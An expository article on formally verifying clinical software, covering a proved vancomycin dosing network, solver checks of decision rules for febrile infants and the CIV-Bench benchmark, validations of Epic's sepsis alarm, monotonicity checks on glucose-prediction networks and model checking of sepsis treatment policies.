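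Measuring the level in the blood also limits the harm when the kidneys fail. Consider a device that instead calculates the level from its own record of doses, as the theorem's definition does. If it always gives the largest dose it can, it settles at about 800 mg every 12 hours, or 66 mg per hour. A patient with normal elimination clears 5 litres of blood per hour (0.1 × 50), so the level averages 13 mg/L. If elimination falls to 0.02 per hour, the patient clears only 1 litre per hour, and the average climbs to about 66 mg/L within a week or two. The device's calculated level would not reflect this rise. Blood tests would reveal it within a day or so, although they have errors and delays that the theorem doesn't model.

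### What the specification leaves out of medicine

The proof does not cover a patient who weighs 110 kg, which is outside its weight range, although such patients need particular care. The FDA label warns that obesity may call for a different dose. Guideline Central's *Therapeutic Monitoring Of Vancomycin For Serious Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus Aureus Infections* (2020) recommends 15 to 20 mg per kilogram of actual body weight for most patients with normal kidney function, which for this patient means 1,650 to 2,200 mg per dose.

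The lower limit on white blood cells excludes patients with neutropenia, a shortage of the white cells that fight bacteria. Vancomycin itself will push some patients below that limit, since the FDA lists neutropenia as a side effect that usually starts a week or more after the first dose. This could not happen in the simulation, which reset any temperature or white cell count that went beyond its limits.

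The equation describes a drug that patients swallow, but doctors treat blood infections, heart valve infections and pneumonia by infusing vancomycin into a vein over an hour or more. The label states that oral vancomycin is "not effective" for these infections, because the gut absorbs very little of it. Doctors give it by mouth only for certain gut infections.

Changing the route of administration would be simple in a one-compartment model. For a rapid injection, the peak is the dose divided by the volume, and the level starts to fall at once. The single compartment is a harder problem. The label reports that after repeated 1-gram infusions, levels average 63 mg/L at the end of the infusion, 23 mg/L two hours later and 8 mg/L eleven hours after the end. The level halves every 1.4 hours over the first two hours and every 5.9 hours over the next nine, so no single elimination rate fits both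 periods. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that models with several compartments are more accurate, but say they chose the simple one to keep the proof manageable.

The proof guarantees that the blood level of vancomycin never crosses a ceiling, whereas clinical guidelines now set a target for exposure over a whole day. *Executive Summary* (Rybak, Le and colleagues), a short version of the 2020 US consensus guideline, recommends a ratio of AUC to MIC between 400 and 600. AUC is the area under the curve of blood level against time, here over 24 hours, and MIC is the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria from growing. With an MIC of 1 mg/L, which the guideline assumes, the target amounts to an average level of about 17 to 25 mg/L.

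A ceiling on the drug level can't express this target. A patient whose level stays just under 30 mg/L all day never crosses a ceiling of 30, but has an AUC of about 720, which is too high. With a ceiling of 20, the exposure can be too low. The largest doses that the property allows in the long run, about 800 mg every 12 hours, give the illustrative patient an AUC of only about 320. The label's usual adult dose of 1 gram every 12 hours would give this patient an AUC of exactly 400, but the level would peak at about 23 mg/L, so a verified controller could not give that dose.

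In older guidelines, 20 mg/L is the top of a target range for the trough, the level just before the next dose. CADTH's *Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring for Serious Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus Infections*, an appraisal by a Canadian health technology agency, notes that the 2020 guideline no longer recommends aiming for troughs of 15 to 20 mg/L. A single reading is a poor guide to the day's exposure. *Real-World Comparison of Trough- and Online-Bayesian-Calculator-Derived AUC0–24/MIC Target Attainment for Vancomycin Monitoring* reports that troughs between 10 and 20 mg/L can occur with widely different AUC/MIC values.

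The new target is uncertain too. It rests on 13 observational studies, and CADTH scored the guideline 29% for the rigour of its development. *Optimizing vancomycin therapy*, a retrospective study, found that AUC predicted kidney damage better than the trough did, but that the usual targets may be unrelated to whether the treatment works. So a proof that a controller always meets the guideline's target would not show that its patients recover. Deciding which property is worth proving requires data on patients' outcomes.

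### The controller that gives almost no drug

A network that ignores its inputs and always outputs a dose of 0.0005 would pass every property that Marabou checks. The dose is greater than zero, as the specification requires. It is below the threshold of 0.001 that applies when the drug level is near the limit, and at lower levels it adds far too little to reach the limit. The theorem in Rocq therefore guarantees that this network will never cause an overdose. But the pump discards such a small dose, so the patient gets no antibiotic.

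Sirman and colleagues trained their network to imitate a plausible dosing rule, so it probably does better than this. But they did not evaluate how well it doses, even on simulated patients, because they wanted only to show that a network can be trained to satisfy the property. Training may even push the network towards low doses, since Daggitt and colleagues report using the specification itself in training, and it penalises only doses that are too large.

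A second property could rule out the empty controller by requiring, for example, a dose of at least 500 mg whenever the temperature is above 38.5 °C and the level is below 5 mg/L. Marabou could check this as easily as the first property, since it is also linear. In the one-compartment model, a dose D adds a total of D/(kₑ·V) to the AUC. This is proportional to the dose, so Rocq could also derive a minimum exposure from a minimum dose.

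Writing both requirements down would also expose conflicts between them. To reach an AUC of 400, the example patient needs an average of 1,000 mg every 12 hours. If the specification required at least that much at every dose, it would contradict the ceiling of 20 mg/L, which allows only 646 mg when 10 mg/L is already present. The solver would then find a counterexample for any network, and the doctors would have to change the ceiling or the target.

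Validation tests whether the doses help patients, first with simulated patients and then with real ones under supervision. Hospitals already study dosing software this way. For instance, *Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients* compares target attainment and kidney safety before and after a change in how intensive-care patients receive their doses.

### How far the method carries over

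Sirman and colleagues argue that the case study applies to any oral drug, because a different drug changes only the constants. They also believe the approach extends to any system of differential equations whose solution is continuous, differentiable almost everywhere, and has a single highest peak. They hope to prove the Rocq part once for this whole class, so that later projects need little new reasoning. They suggest also using the approach for networks that learn from existing treatment data which doses give patients the best outcomes, and for dosing drugs that raise blood pressure.

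These claims go somewhat too far. Besides a peak, the induction requires the contributions of separate doses to add up. With some drugs, elimination reaches a maximum rate as the level in the blood rises. Two doses together then leave more drug in the blood than the sum of their separate curves, so the induction fails. The network's property also has to be linear, unless the engineers have a solver that accepts non-linear ones. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that not every system has a suitable linear property and that deriving one takes considerable work. They expect this work to deter industries without a critical safety requirement.

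However, most of that work doesn't have to be repeated when the network changes, because the Rocq proof doesn't refer to the network's weights. If a hospital retrains the network on its own patients or replaces it with a larger one, it only has to rerun Marabou's part.

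## Clinical decision rules checked over every input

The vancomycin controller was small enough for a solver to analyse, but the language models used to draft care plans or answer patients' messages are far too large. Engineers can instead leave the model unverified and put a layer of explicit rules between it and the patient. For instance, a rule can block a recommendation to send a feverish infant home when a blood test is abnormal. As long as nothing can bypass or override the rules, a proof about them holds for any model output, and it stays valid when the hospital switches to a newer model.

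The idea predates these models. *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT* (2019) proposed using SMT solvers to check software that advises clinicians. Some researchers now want formally verified layers around general-purpose AI systems.

In *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), Sanjay Basu and four colleagues at Waymark compared a solver with other ways of checking such rules. Waymark provides free medical and social services to patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Their benchmark, CIV-Bench, has 832 items, each with a synthetic set of rules and a safety property. The rules can violate the property in 612 items but not in the other 220. One property is that the rules never recommend two drugs that must not be combined. Another is that any sign of self-harm takes priority over routine tasks.

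### From a guideline to a solver query

Basu and colleagues also encoded three published guidelines. One is *Evaluation and Management of Well-Appearing Febrile Infants 8 to 60 Days Old*, by Pantell, Roberts and colleagues, from the American Academy of Pediatrics. It covers infants who have a fever but look well, and advises doctors on which of them to keep in hospital. A few of these infants have bacteria in the blood or meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain.

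The encoding has six inputs. Age in days can take 53 values, and the other five are yes-or-no questions:

- Is the temperature above 38.5 °C?
- Is C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, above 20 mg/L?
- Is the count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, above 4,000 per cubic millimetre?
- Is procalcitonin, another blood marker, at least 0.5 ng/mL?
- Is the urine test positive?

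This gives 53 × 2⁵ = 1,696 combinations. In simplified form, the rules become a single nested expression:

decision = "admit" if age ≤ 21; otherwise "keep" if any answer is yes; otherwise "home"

The property is that the decision is never "home" if the infant is 21 days old or younger or any answer is yes. Basu and colleagues gave Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, the expression, the limits on the inputs and the negated property, which is that the decision is "home" even though the infant is 21 days old or younger or at least one answer is yes. The expression gives "home" only when the infant is older than 21 days and all five answers are no, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds for all 1,696 combinations.

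The team then left the neutrophil count out of the rule for sending infants home but kept it in the property. Z3 returned a counterexample in which a 22-day-old with a neutrophil count above 4,000 and otherwise normal results was sent home. The same fault affects 39 combinations of inputs, one for each age from 22 to 60 days.

The researchers planted similar errors in the other two guidelines. Severe high blood pressure in pregnancy needs urgent treatment if the upper reading is at least 160 or the lower one is at least 110. When "and" replaced "or", the rules left a patient with only one high reading untreated. In the stroke guideline, a missing limit on the lower reading allowed a clot-dissolving drug for a patient whose blood pressure was too high for it. These mistakes are plausible, but because the researchers planted all three, the results don't show how often hospitals make them.

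The check catches a transcription error because the criteria are written twice, once in the rules and once in the property. If the same person misreads the guideline and leaves the neutrophil count out of both, the solver will prove the faulty version safe. Having a second person write the property from the guideline, without looking at the rules, therefore helps. Even careful readers may differ, because Pantell and colleagues give the cut-off for C-reactive protein as "above 20" in their charts but "20 or above" in part of the text.

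Solvers can also compare guidelines with each other, which matters for patients with several diseases. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) encodes each rule as a condition that implies an action. The solver Z3 can then search for a patient who meets the conditions of two rules with incompatible actions.

Checking 1,696 combinations doesn't require a solver, because a short program that runs the rules on each one proves the same thing. Solvers become useful when there are too many combinations to try, such as the roughly one trillion that forty yes-or-no inputs give.

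### Properties that span several visits

If a patient tells a nurse that they have nowhere to live, the rules should keep a task open until somebody has dealt with the problem, however many visits that takes. In one CIV-Bench item, a faulty maintenance rule closes the task after several visits although nobody has helped the patient.

Basu and colleagues use bounded model checking to find such faults. The program makes one copy of the record's variables for each visit and adds constraints that link each copy to the next according to the rules. The solver searches for a sequence of events that leads to a violation. If the maintenance rule closes the task at the fourth visit, a search limited to three visits misses the sequence that a five-visit search would return. Finding no violation therefore rules one out only for sequences up to the chosen length.

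A method called k-induction can extend the result to any number of visits. It needs two proofs:

1. The property holds in the first k states of every sequence.
2. Whenever it holds in k states in a row, it also holds in the next one.

With k = 1, this is ordinary induction, as in the vancomycin proof. The second proof can fail even when the property is true, because the solver may start from a combination of values that no real record could reach. A larger k rules out some of these unreachable starting points but makes the query harder to solve. Basu and colleagues limit the time for this step, and the verifier should return "unknown" if neither method settles the question.

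### The comparison with tests, language models and physicians

Scoring the methods required ground truth that did not come from the solver. A program ran the rules about a single visit on every possible input and recorded whether the property ever failed. For sequences of visits, it explored every state the record could reach. It also confirmed the violation in each faulty item by replaying it. This ground truth describes only the rule sets, not patients, diagnoses or outcomes.

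| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Violations reported as "holds" | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 612 | 0 | 0 | 3 ms |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 602 | 11 | 6 | 30.2 s |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 43 | 4 ms |

The two language models read each rule set and property, with the rules given neutral names so that the wording would not reveal the answer. All 17 of Qwen3-8B's wrong verdicts were on items made deliberately hard, for example by placing one crucial rule among many irrelevant ones. On the ordinary clinical items, both models found all 528 violations and raised no false alarms.

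Random testing missed violations that depend on a rare combination or a particular order of events. It found every violation that required up to four conditions or visits, but only 56.5% of those that required six and 35.7% of those that required twelve. If a fault appears only after one exact sequence of six events, and each event can be one of four types, a random six-event sequence has a 1 in 4,096 chance of triggering it. A thousand such sequences have a 78% chance of missing it.

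But in the comparison, passing every test also counts as a claim that the property holds. By the rule of three, 1,000 passing tests show only that fewer than about 0.3% of random inputs fail, and a tester who reported just that would usually be right. In the fever guideline, one targeted test for each criterion would have exposed the missing neutrophil count.

Three physicians, from internal, emergency and hospital medicine, reviewed 30 of the items without seeing the answers. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations and raised one false alarm. They found only one of the four violations that required six conditions. They often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the same items, Z3 and the language-model judge found all 20 violations, and random testing found 18.

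This is useful evidence that hospitals should not rely on physicians to trace how dozens of rules interact. It is little evidence of how well physicians review safety, because they only had to decide whether the rules could violate a given property. They did not have to judge whether the property was medically sound, which is the question that requires their training.

### How a proved rule could still harm a patient

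A 25-day-old girl with early bacterial meningitis could have a fever of 38.3 °C and normal blood and urine tests. The encoded rules would send her home, which satisfies the property that Z3 proved. Single markers can miss such cases. Pantell and colleagues report that 20% of febrile infants with bacterial meningitis had procalcitonin below 0.5 ng/mL, and that 39% in a group of 46 had neutrophil counts below 4,000.

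At 22 to 28 days, the guideline also allows care at home only if a sample of spinal fluid is normal or shows a common virus, and it advises a hospital stay if nobody has taken a sample. Infants who do go home should get an antibiotic by injection and a second examination within 24 hours. The encoding can't represent these requirements because spinal fluid, antibiotics and follow-up are not among the six inputs. Omitting them would not harm most infants, since bacterial meningitis affects only about one febrile infant in 200 to 250 at this age. In three studies, the combined criteria missed none of 21 cases in infants under 28 days. Pantell and colleagues also grade their advice on infants without a spinal fluid sample as weak. Still, leaving the requirements out is a medical decision, and a reader told only that the network was "proved safe" would not know that someone had made it.

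For older infants the property is too strict. If an infant of 29 to 60 days has a positive urine test but normal blood markers, the guideline permits treatment at home with oral antibiotics. For infants with an abnormal blood marker, Shaughnessy (2021) summarises the advice as "may hospitalize". The property forbids discharge in both cases. Rules that followed the guideline more closely would fail the check, and the solver might return as a counterexample a 40-day-old whom a doctor had correctly sent home with antibiotics. An engineer who changed the rules to pass the check would send more infants to hospital, where they could catch other infections.

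A physician on Basu and colleagues' team wrote the properties as illustrations. The team warns that real contraindications and triage rules often have exceptions, which the specification has to include.

The yes-or-no inputs also can't represent a test that hasn't been done. Many US hospitals can't get a procalcitonin result quickly. When there is no result, Pantell and colleagues raise the neutrophil cut-off to 5,200 and count a temperature above 38.5 °C as a warning sign. The encoding uses 4,000 and counts the temperature whether or not there is a result.

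CIV-Bench covers missing information in another group of items, which requires that replacing an important fact with "unknown" never makes a case less urgent. To check this, the solver uses two copies of the rules that receive the same patient, except that one receives "unknown" in place of that fact. It then searches for a case in which that copy assigns lower urgency than the other.

Even a perfect encoding would reproduce the guideline's mistakes. Pantell and colleagues estimate that existing prediction rules miss 3% to 8% of cases of bacteria in the blood. ACEP's *PEM Section Newsletter* (2026), published by a US association of emergency physicians, reports patient data on a similar rule that combines urine, neutrophils and procalcitonin. Among 1,537 infants aged up to 28 days, the rule had a sensitivity of 94.2%, so it classed as low risk about one in 17 of those who had an infection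 the rule is meant to detect. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 85.6% to 97.8%. Researchers can measure sensitivity only by finding out which infants were infected.

It can also change as bacteria change. *E. coli* has replaced group B *Streptococcus* as the most common cause of bacteria in the blood at this age, which has made neutrophil counts less useful. The Academy's guidelines expire after five years unless it renews them, so this one was due to expire in August 2026. A proof that software follows the 2021 text stays valid even if the text becomes outdated.

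### Is proof a different class of evidence?

Basu and colleagues had predicted that the solver would find more violations than the other methods, but GPT-5.5 matched it. They argue that a proof is distinctive because of the kind of evidence it provides, not because it detects more violations.

Z3 and GPT-5.5 both produced counterexamples that showed violations. The researchers confirmed all of them by running the rules, so they are equally convincing whichever method found them.

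The argument for using Z3 is much stronger when a rule set passes. Z3's verdict follows from the rules, whereas GPT-5.5's is credible because the model was right about other rule sets, and the next one may be harder. Qwen3-8B, for example, had a perfect record on ordinary items but not on hard ones. Even on items like the ones tested, GPT-5.5's record of 612 out of 612 is compatible with missing about one violation in 200.

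However, running the rules on every input also gives a proof without a solver, and the researchers obtained their ground truth for single visits this way. The benchmark's items were all small enough for exhaustive search, so the comparison doesn't show how well Z3 would work on larger rule layers, where its advantage over enumeration should matter most. Basu and colleagues have not tried Z3 on a system in use. They note that real rules would be larger, involve doses and time intervals, and take longer to check.

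Z3 is about 2,000 times faster than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 would need only about 80 minutes for the whole benchmark. A hospital that changes its rules once a month would have time to run both.

A "holds" verdict also depends on the code around the solver. During the study, the verifier briefly reported a solver timeout as "holds". This mistake is easy to make because a program that checks only for "satisfiable" treats "unknown" as a proof. The researchers found the bug because they were counting verdicts that contradicted the ground truth. A hospital checking its own rules has no ground truth to compare against. It could require proof certificates, or it could include rule sets with known violations in every run, some of them hard enough to make the solver time out.

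### When a language model fills in the inputs

The rules need definite values, but clinical notes and patients' messages are free text, which Basu and colleagues exclude from their proofs. In practice, a person or a program has to turn a doctor's note into "neutrophils above 4,000: yes". If a language model wrongly answers no, the rules may recommend sending the infant home, and the proof would still hold. Some inputs are hard even for doctors to judge. The fever guideline applies only to infants who look well, but when experienced pediatricians could choose a middle category, they put about a quarter of infants in it.

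Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, measured how this step affects a proved rule layer. Two trainees in clinical psychology defined four rules for chatbot replies about mental health. One rule is that a reply to a person in crisis must include the US emergency number 911 or the crisis line 988. The rules use 16 facts about the message and the reply. The researchers proved seven properties with Z3 and ran further checks on all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. When the system runs, a text search looks for the two numbers, and the language model Llama-3.3-70B supplies the other 15 facts. If the model can't determine a fact, the system assumes the more cautious value.

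On 81 messages where the clinicians' labels indicated no violation of the crisis rule, the proved layer raised 39 false alarms. The same language model raised 23 when it judged the replies directly from the text of the rules. Each missed 2 of the 13 violations, but 13 cases are too few to show a difference in how often they miss violations.

The extraction step was also fragile. After the clinicians revised the rules, the researchers reworded the questions they put to the language model. On 500 borderline prompts, the share of replies that the system blocked rose from 6% to 16%. The revised rules accounted for only six of the 50 additional blocks. The rest came from the new wording, which led the model to leave more facts undetermined. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for use. They also credit the explicit rules with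 letting them trace each block to a named rule and fact.

Some extraction errors can be detected because they produce contradictions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, which uses a solver to decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. It adds constraints between related facts, such as that a patient can't currently have a disease and also never have had it. A contradiction indicates an extraction error. But if the model fails to extract the disease at all, the facts are consistent and the error goes undetected.

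The source document can be wrong too. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues tested six language models that wrote entries in simulated radiology records, some of which contained a misleading outside document. Eleven fixed rules checked, for example, whether a cited source existed and belonged to the right examination. With the rules in place, the share of runs with a serious error fell only from 19.4% to 16.7%, and the confidence interval is consistent with no change. The rules' main limitation is that an entry can satisfy them and still be wrong. In one scenario, a letter from another hospital places a collapsed lung on the wrong side. An entry that repeats the mistake cites a real source for the right patient, so it can pass the rules about sources. Nobody had formally verified the rules, but a proof would not have removed this limitation.

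Rules can also fail because they interrupt too often. UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE*, the registration of a planned Waymark trial led by Basu, mentions an earlier trial with null results, in which a general set of fixed rules raised about 30 or more warnings per visit. Only a trial could show whether the warnings helped anyone, even if a solver had proved that each one followed from the rules.

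Another Waymark trial, which began in May 2026, tests a safety layer with 3,206 clinical rules. According to Waymark's *ANCHOR Validation Trial in High-Risk Multidisciplinary Care*, physicians who don't know which patients had the safety layer will judge whether the final decisions missed a dangerous diagnosis, underestimated urgency, recommended a contraindicated drug or failed to escalate. Waymark plans to enrol 240 patients, which is too few for a definitive answer, according to the registration.

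## Sepsis and diabetes models: what patient data caught and what formal checks caught

Some clinical software learns from patient records instead of following written rules. Developers usually judge such a model by comparing its predictions with what happened to other patients. This comparison showed that a widely used sepsis alarm missed most cases, which no solver could have discovered from the model alone. For a set of models that predict blood glucose, a solver found a dangerous error that the same kind of comparison had not revealed.

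### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

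Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the alarm against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert |
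|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The alarm missed 67% of the cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. In only 183 stays, it identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The threshold was a fair choice, since it was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

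A model's discrimination, also called AUROC, is the chance that it gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Much of the difference comes from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted, when they are of little use. Singh doesn't call Epic's analysis wrong, but says its definition is not the one that matters to patients.

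### The second version

These figures describe the original model in 2018 and 2019. Later evaluations also found that it performed poorly. One of these, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), tested it in two county emergency departments. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

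Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the new version:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

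The new version was better at every site, but the score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms.

Even with good patient data, the result depends on how researchers evaluate a model's scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they took one score per stay, the highest before sepsis or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it, discrimination was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, discrimination fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.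 Muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered discrimination to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alert can silence the alarm just before a patient develops sepsis.

The sepsis labels are imperfect too. Both studies used a definition that requires orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as not having had it. At the four health systems, the alarm was also in use during the study, so an alert may have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which can make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because the rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions. The Boston study avoided this problem by running the alarm silently, but neither study measured whether the alarm saves lives.

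### What a solver could have checked

To rule out missed cases, an engineer might try to prove that the score is at least 6 for every record of a patient who is about to develop sepsis. The property is simple, but nobody can specify which records it covers. A program can apply the definition of sepsis, but it needs test results and orders from later in the stay. Two patients can have identical records at noon, and only one of them may have sepsis by evening.

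A realistic requirement would therefore set rates, such as alerting staff to 60% of sepsis cases with at least a quarter of the alerts correct. Whether a model meets them depends on how often each kind of patient record leads to sepsis. The model's equations don't contain that information, so it has to come from following patients.

Checking a narrower property could have exposed one likely cause of the failure. Wong and colleagues report that the original model used antibiotics as an input, which may have contributed to its poor performance. An engineer could have required the score to stay the same when an antibiotic order is added and nothing else changes. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The property holds only if the weight for antibiotics is zero, so anyone with access to the weights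 could have checked it without a solver.

A failed check would have warned hospitals that the score partly reflected what their doctors already suspected. But the model was proprietary, and someone would first have had to realise that using antibiotics as an input was a problem. Passing the check would not have shown that the alarm worked, because a model that ignores antibiotics can still miss two-thirds of cases.

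### A glucose model that reversed the effect of insulin

People with type 1 diabetes can't make insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that chooses the doses. Some proposed designs use a neural network to predict how the patient's glucose will respond.

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, trained three neural networks on sensor and pump data from clinical trial participants. Each network takes the glucose readings and insulin doses of the past 30 minutes, at five-minute intervals, and predicts the glucose level an hour later. The researchers then checked whether the networks conform to a basic law of physiology, that more insulin must never raise the predicted glucose if everything else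 stays the same.

This law compares two predictions, so the researchers joined two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same 14 inputs, except that one insulin dose is up to 0.1 units larger in the second copy. If F is the network, x the inputs and x′ the inputs with the larger dose, the difference is

z = F(x′) − F(x)

A solver computes an upper bound on z over the whole declared input range. If the bound is zero or less, the law holds for that dose. A bigger increase is a series of small ones, so the proof covers it too. The researchers repeated the check for each of the seven insulin inputs.

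The declared range allowed glucose from 40 to 400 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), changing by at most 25 mg/dL between readings. The dose under test could be from 0 to 5 units. The other doses could be at most 0.1 units, because two large doses within half an hour would be unusual.

| Model | Typical error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% of the true value | Obeys the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 46 | 63% | No |
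| Network that processes insulin and glucose separately at first | 47 | 62% | No |
| The same, with restricted weights | 46 | 61% | Yes, proved |
| Assume glucose stays the same | 56 | 58% | Yes, because it ignores insulin |

The three networks are about equally accurate, so the test on patient data gave no reason to reject any of them. But in the first two, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the predicted blood glucose by about 25 mg/dL.

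The solver's first counterexample was unrealistic because its glucose readings zigzagged in a way patients' readings seldom do. Kushner and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 10,800 glucose sequences from the trial and let the solver vary only the insulin. The violations were almost as large. In one real sequence, glucose had fallen to 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The second network predicted 181 mg/dL an hour later if the patient had received 0.21 units of insulin 15 minutes earlier, and 208 mg/dL if the dose had been 0.31 units.

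That sequence also shows a weakness in the first declared range. Glucose fell from 72 to 43 in the last five minutes, a drop of 29, but the researchers had assumed that it changes by no more than 25. An artificial pancreas would have to handle such a reading whether the drop was real or a sensor error.

### Why accurate predictions hid the error

People often take a large dose of insulin just before a meal. The meal raises their glucose before the insulin lowers it. The networks had no information about meals, which people record unreliably, so a network can learn that glucose rises after insulin. The researchers had excluded sequences with a known meal between the inputs and the predicted value, but this did not prevent the error, perhaps because some meals went unrecorded.

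The test data came from the same people with the same habits, so a network that has learned this pattern still predicts well. The violations were smaller at high glucose levels, where people often take insulin to correct a high reading without eating. High readings also made up 48% of the data, while only 6% were below 70 mg/dL. The networks were therefore less reliable at low glucose levels, where too much insulin is most dangerous.

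This error is dangerous in an artificial pancreas, which uses the network to compare possible insulin doses before giving one. Suppose a patient's glucose is 60 mg/dL, and the network predicts that it will stay at 60 without insulin and rise by 25 mg/dL for every 0.1 units given. A controller with a target of 110 would give 0.2 units. The insulin would lower the patient's glucose further, and the controller would respond to the lower reading by giving more. Commercial pumps can't deliver anything to raise glucose again, and insulin can act for more than seven hours. Very low glucose can cause coma or death.

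The third network avoids the error by design. During training, the program sets to zero any insulin weight that would become positive and any weight in the later layers that would become negative. More insulin can then only lower the network's signals or leave them unchanged. This argument doesn't depend on the declared range, so it also covers the drop from 72 to 43.

The law concerns only the direction of the effect, and the third network is still off by more than 20% in 39% of its predictions. Engineers need patient measurements to find out whether a dose lowers glucose by the right amount.

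### Exact probabilities in a model of past patients

If requirements for a sepsis alarm have to be rates, researchers can estimate from patient records how patients' conditions change, then prove properties of the resulting model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for treatment rather than alarms. Its environment model is ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark that other researchers built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients.

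Like the model behind ACAS Xu, the benchmark is a Markov decision process. It sorts patients' conditions into about 700 groups according to 47 measurements. For each group, a treatment policy chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The probability that a patient moves from one group to another after each treatment comes from the records. Every path ends in survival or death, judged 90 days later.

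Probabilistic model checking computes how likely an event is in such a model. Let p(s) be the highest possible chance of survival for a patient in group s. It satisfies

p(s) = max over treatments a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under treatment a. The value of p is 1 after survival and 0 after death. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the worst policy. COOL-MC passes these calculations to a model checker called Storm and lets users ask about medical conditions, such as severe organ failure:

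| Event | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The patient survives | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| The patient survives without ever having severe organ failure | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| The patient has severe organ failure and high lactate together | 20.5% | 41.5% |

Severe organ failure here means a score in the worst quarter. Lactate is a substance in the blood whose level rises in severe sepsis.

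Gross then trained a neural network to choose treatments. It first imitated the best policy and then practised in the model, where a safeguard replaced any suboptimal choice. The trained network achieved the highest possible survival rate, 87.5%. The checker also showed that 54% of patients would at some point receive the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors.

A further analysis found a weakness that the survival figure didn't reveal. In 93.4% of the groups, the network's choice depended most on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That strategy could fail in patients whose earlier treatment was unusual. The analysis doesn't show how often, because the benchmark contains only typical values for each group.

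### How errors in the records enter the proof

The 87.5% is exact for the benchmark, but the benchmark's probabilities come from records of what doctors did between 2001 and 2012. Doctors give stronger treatment to patients who look worse, and some of what they see at the bedside is not among the 47 measurements. The records therefore mix the effect of a treatment with the reason for giving it, a problem called confounding.

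In a hypothetical example, the model puts 200 patients in the same group. Half of them look sicker to their doctors, and their risk of dying is 40% without a certain drug and 30% with it. For the other half, the risk is 10% without the drug and 5% with it. Doctors give the drug to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among sicker patients | 24 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
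| Deaths among the others | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
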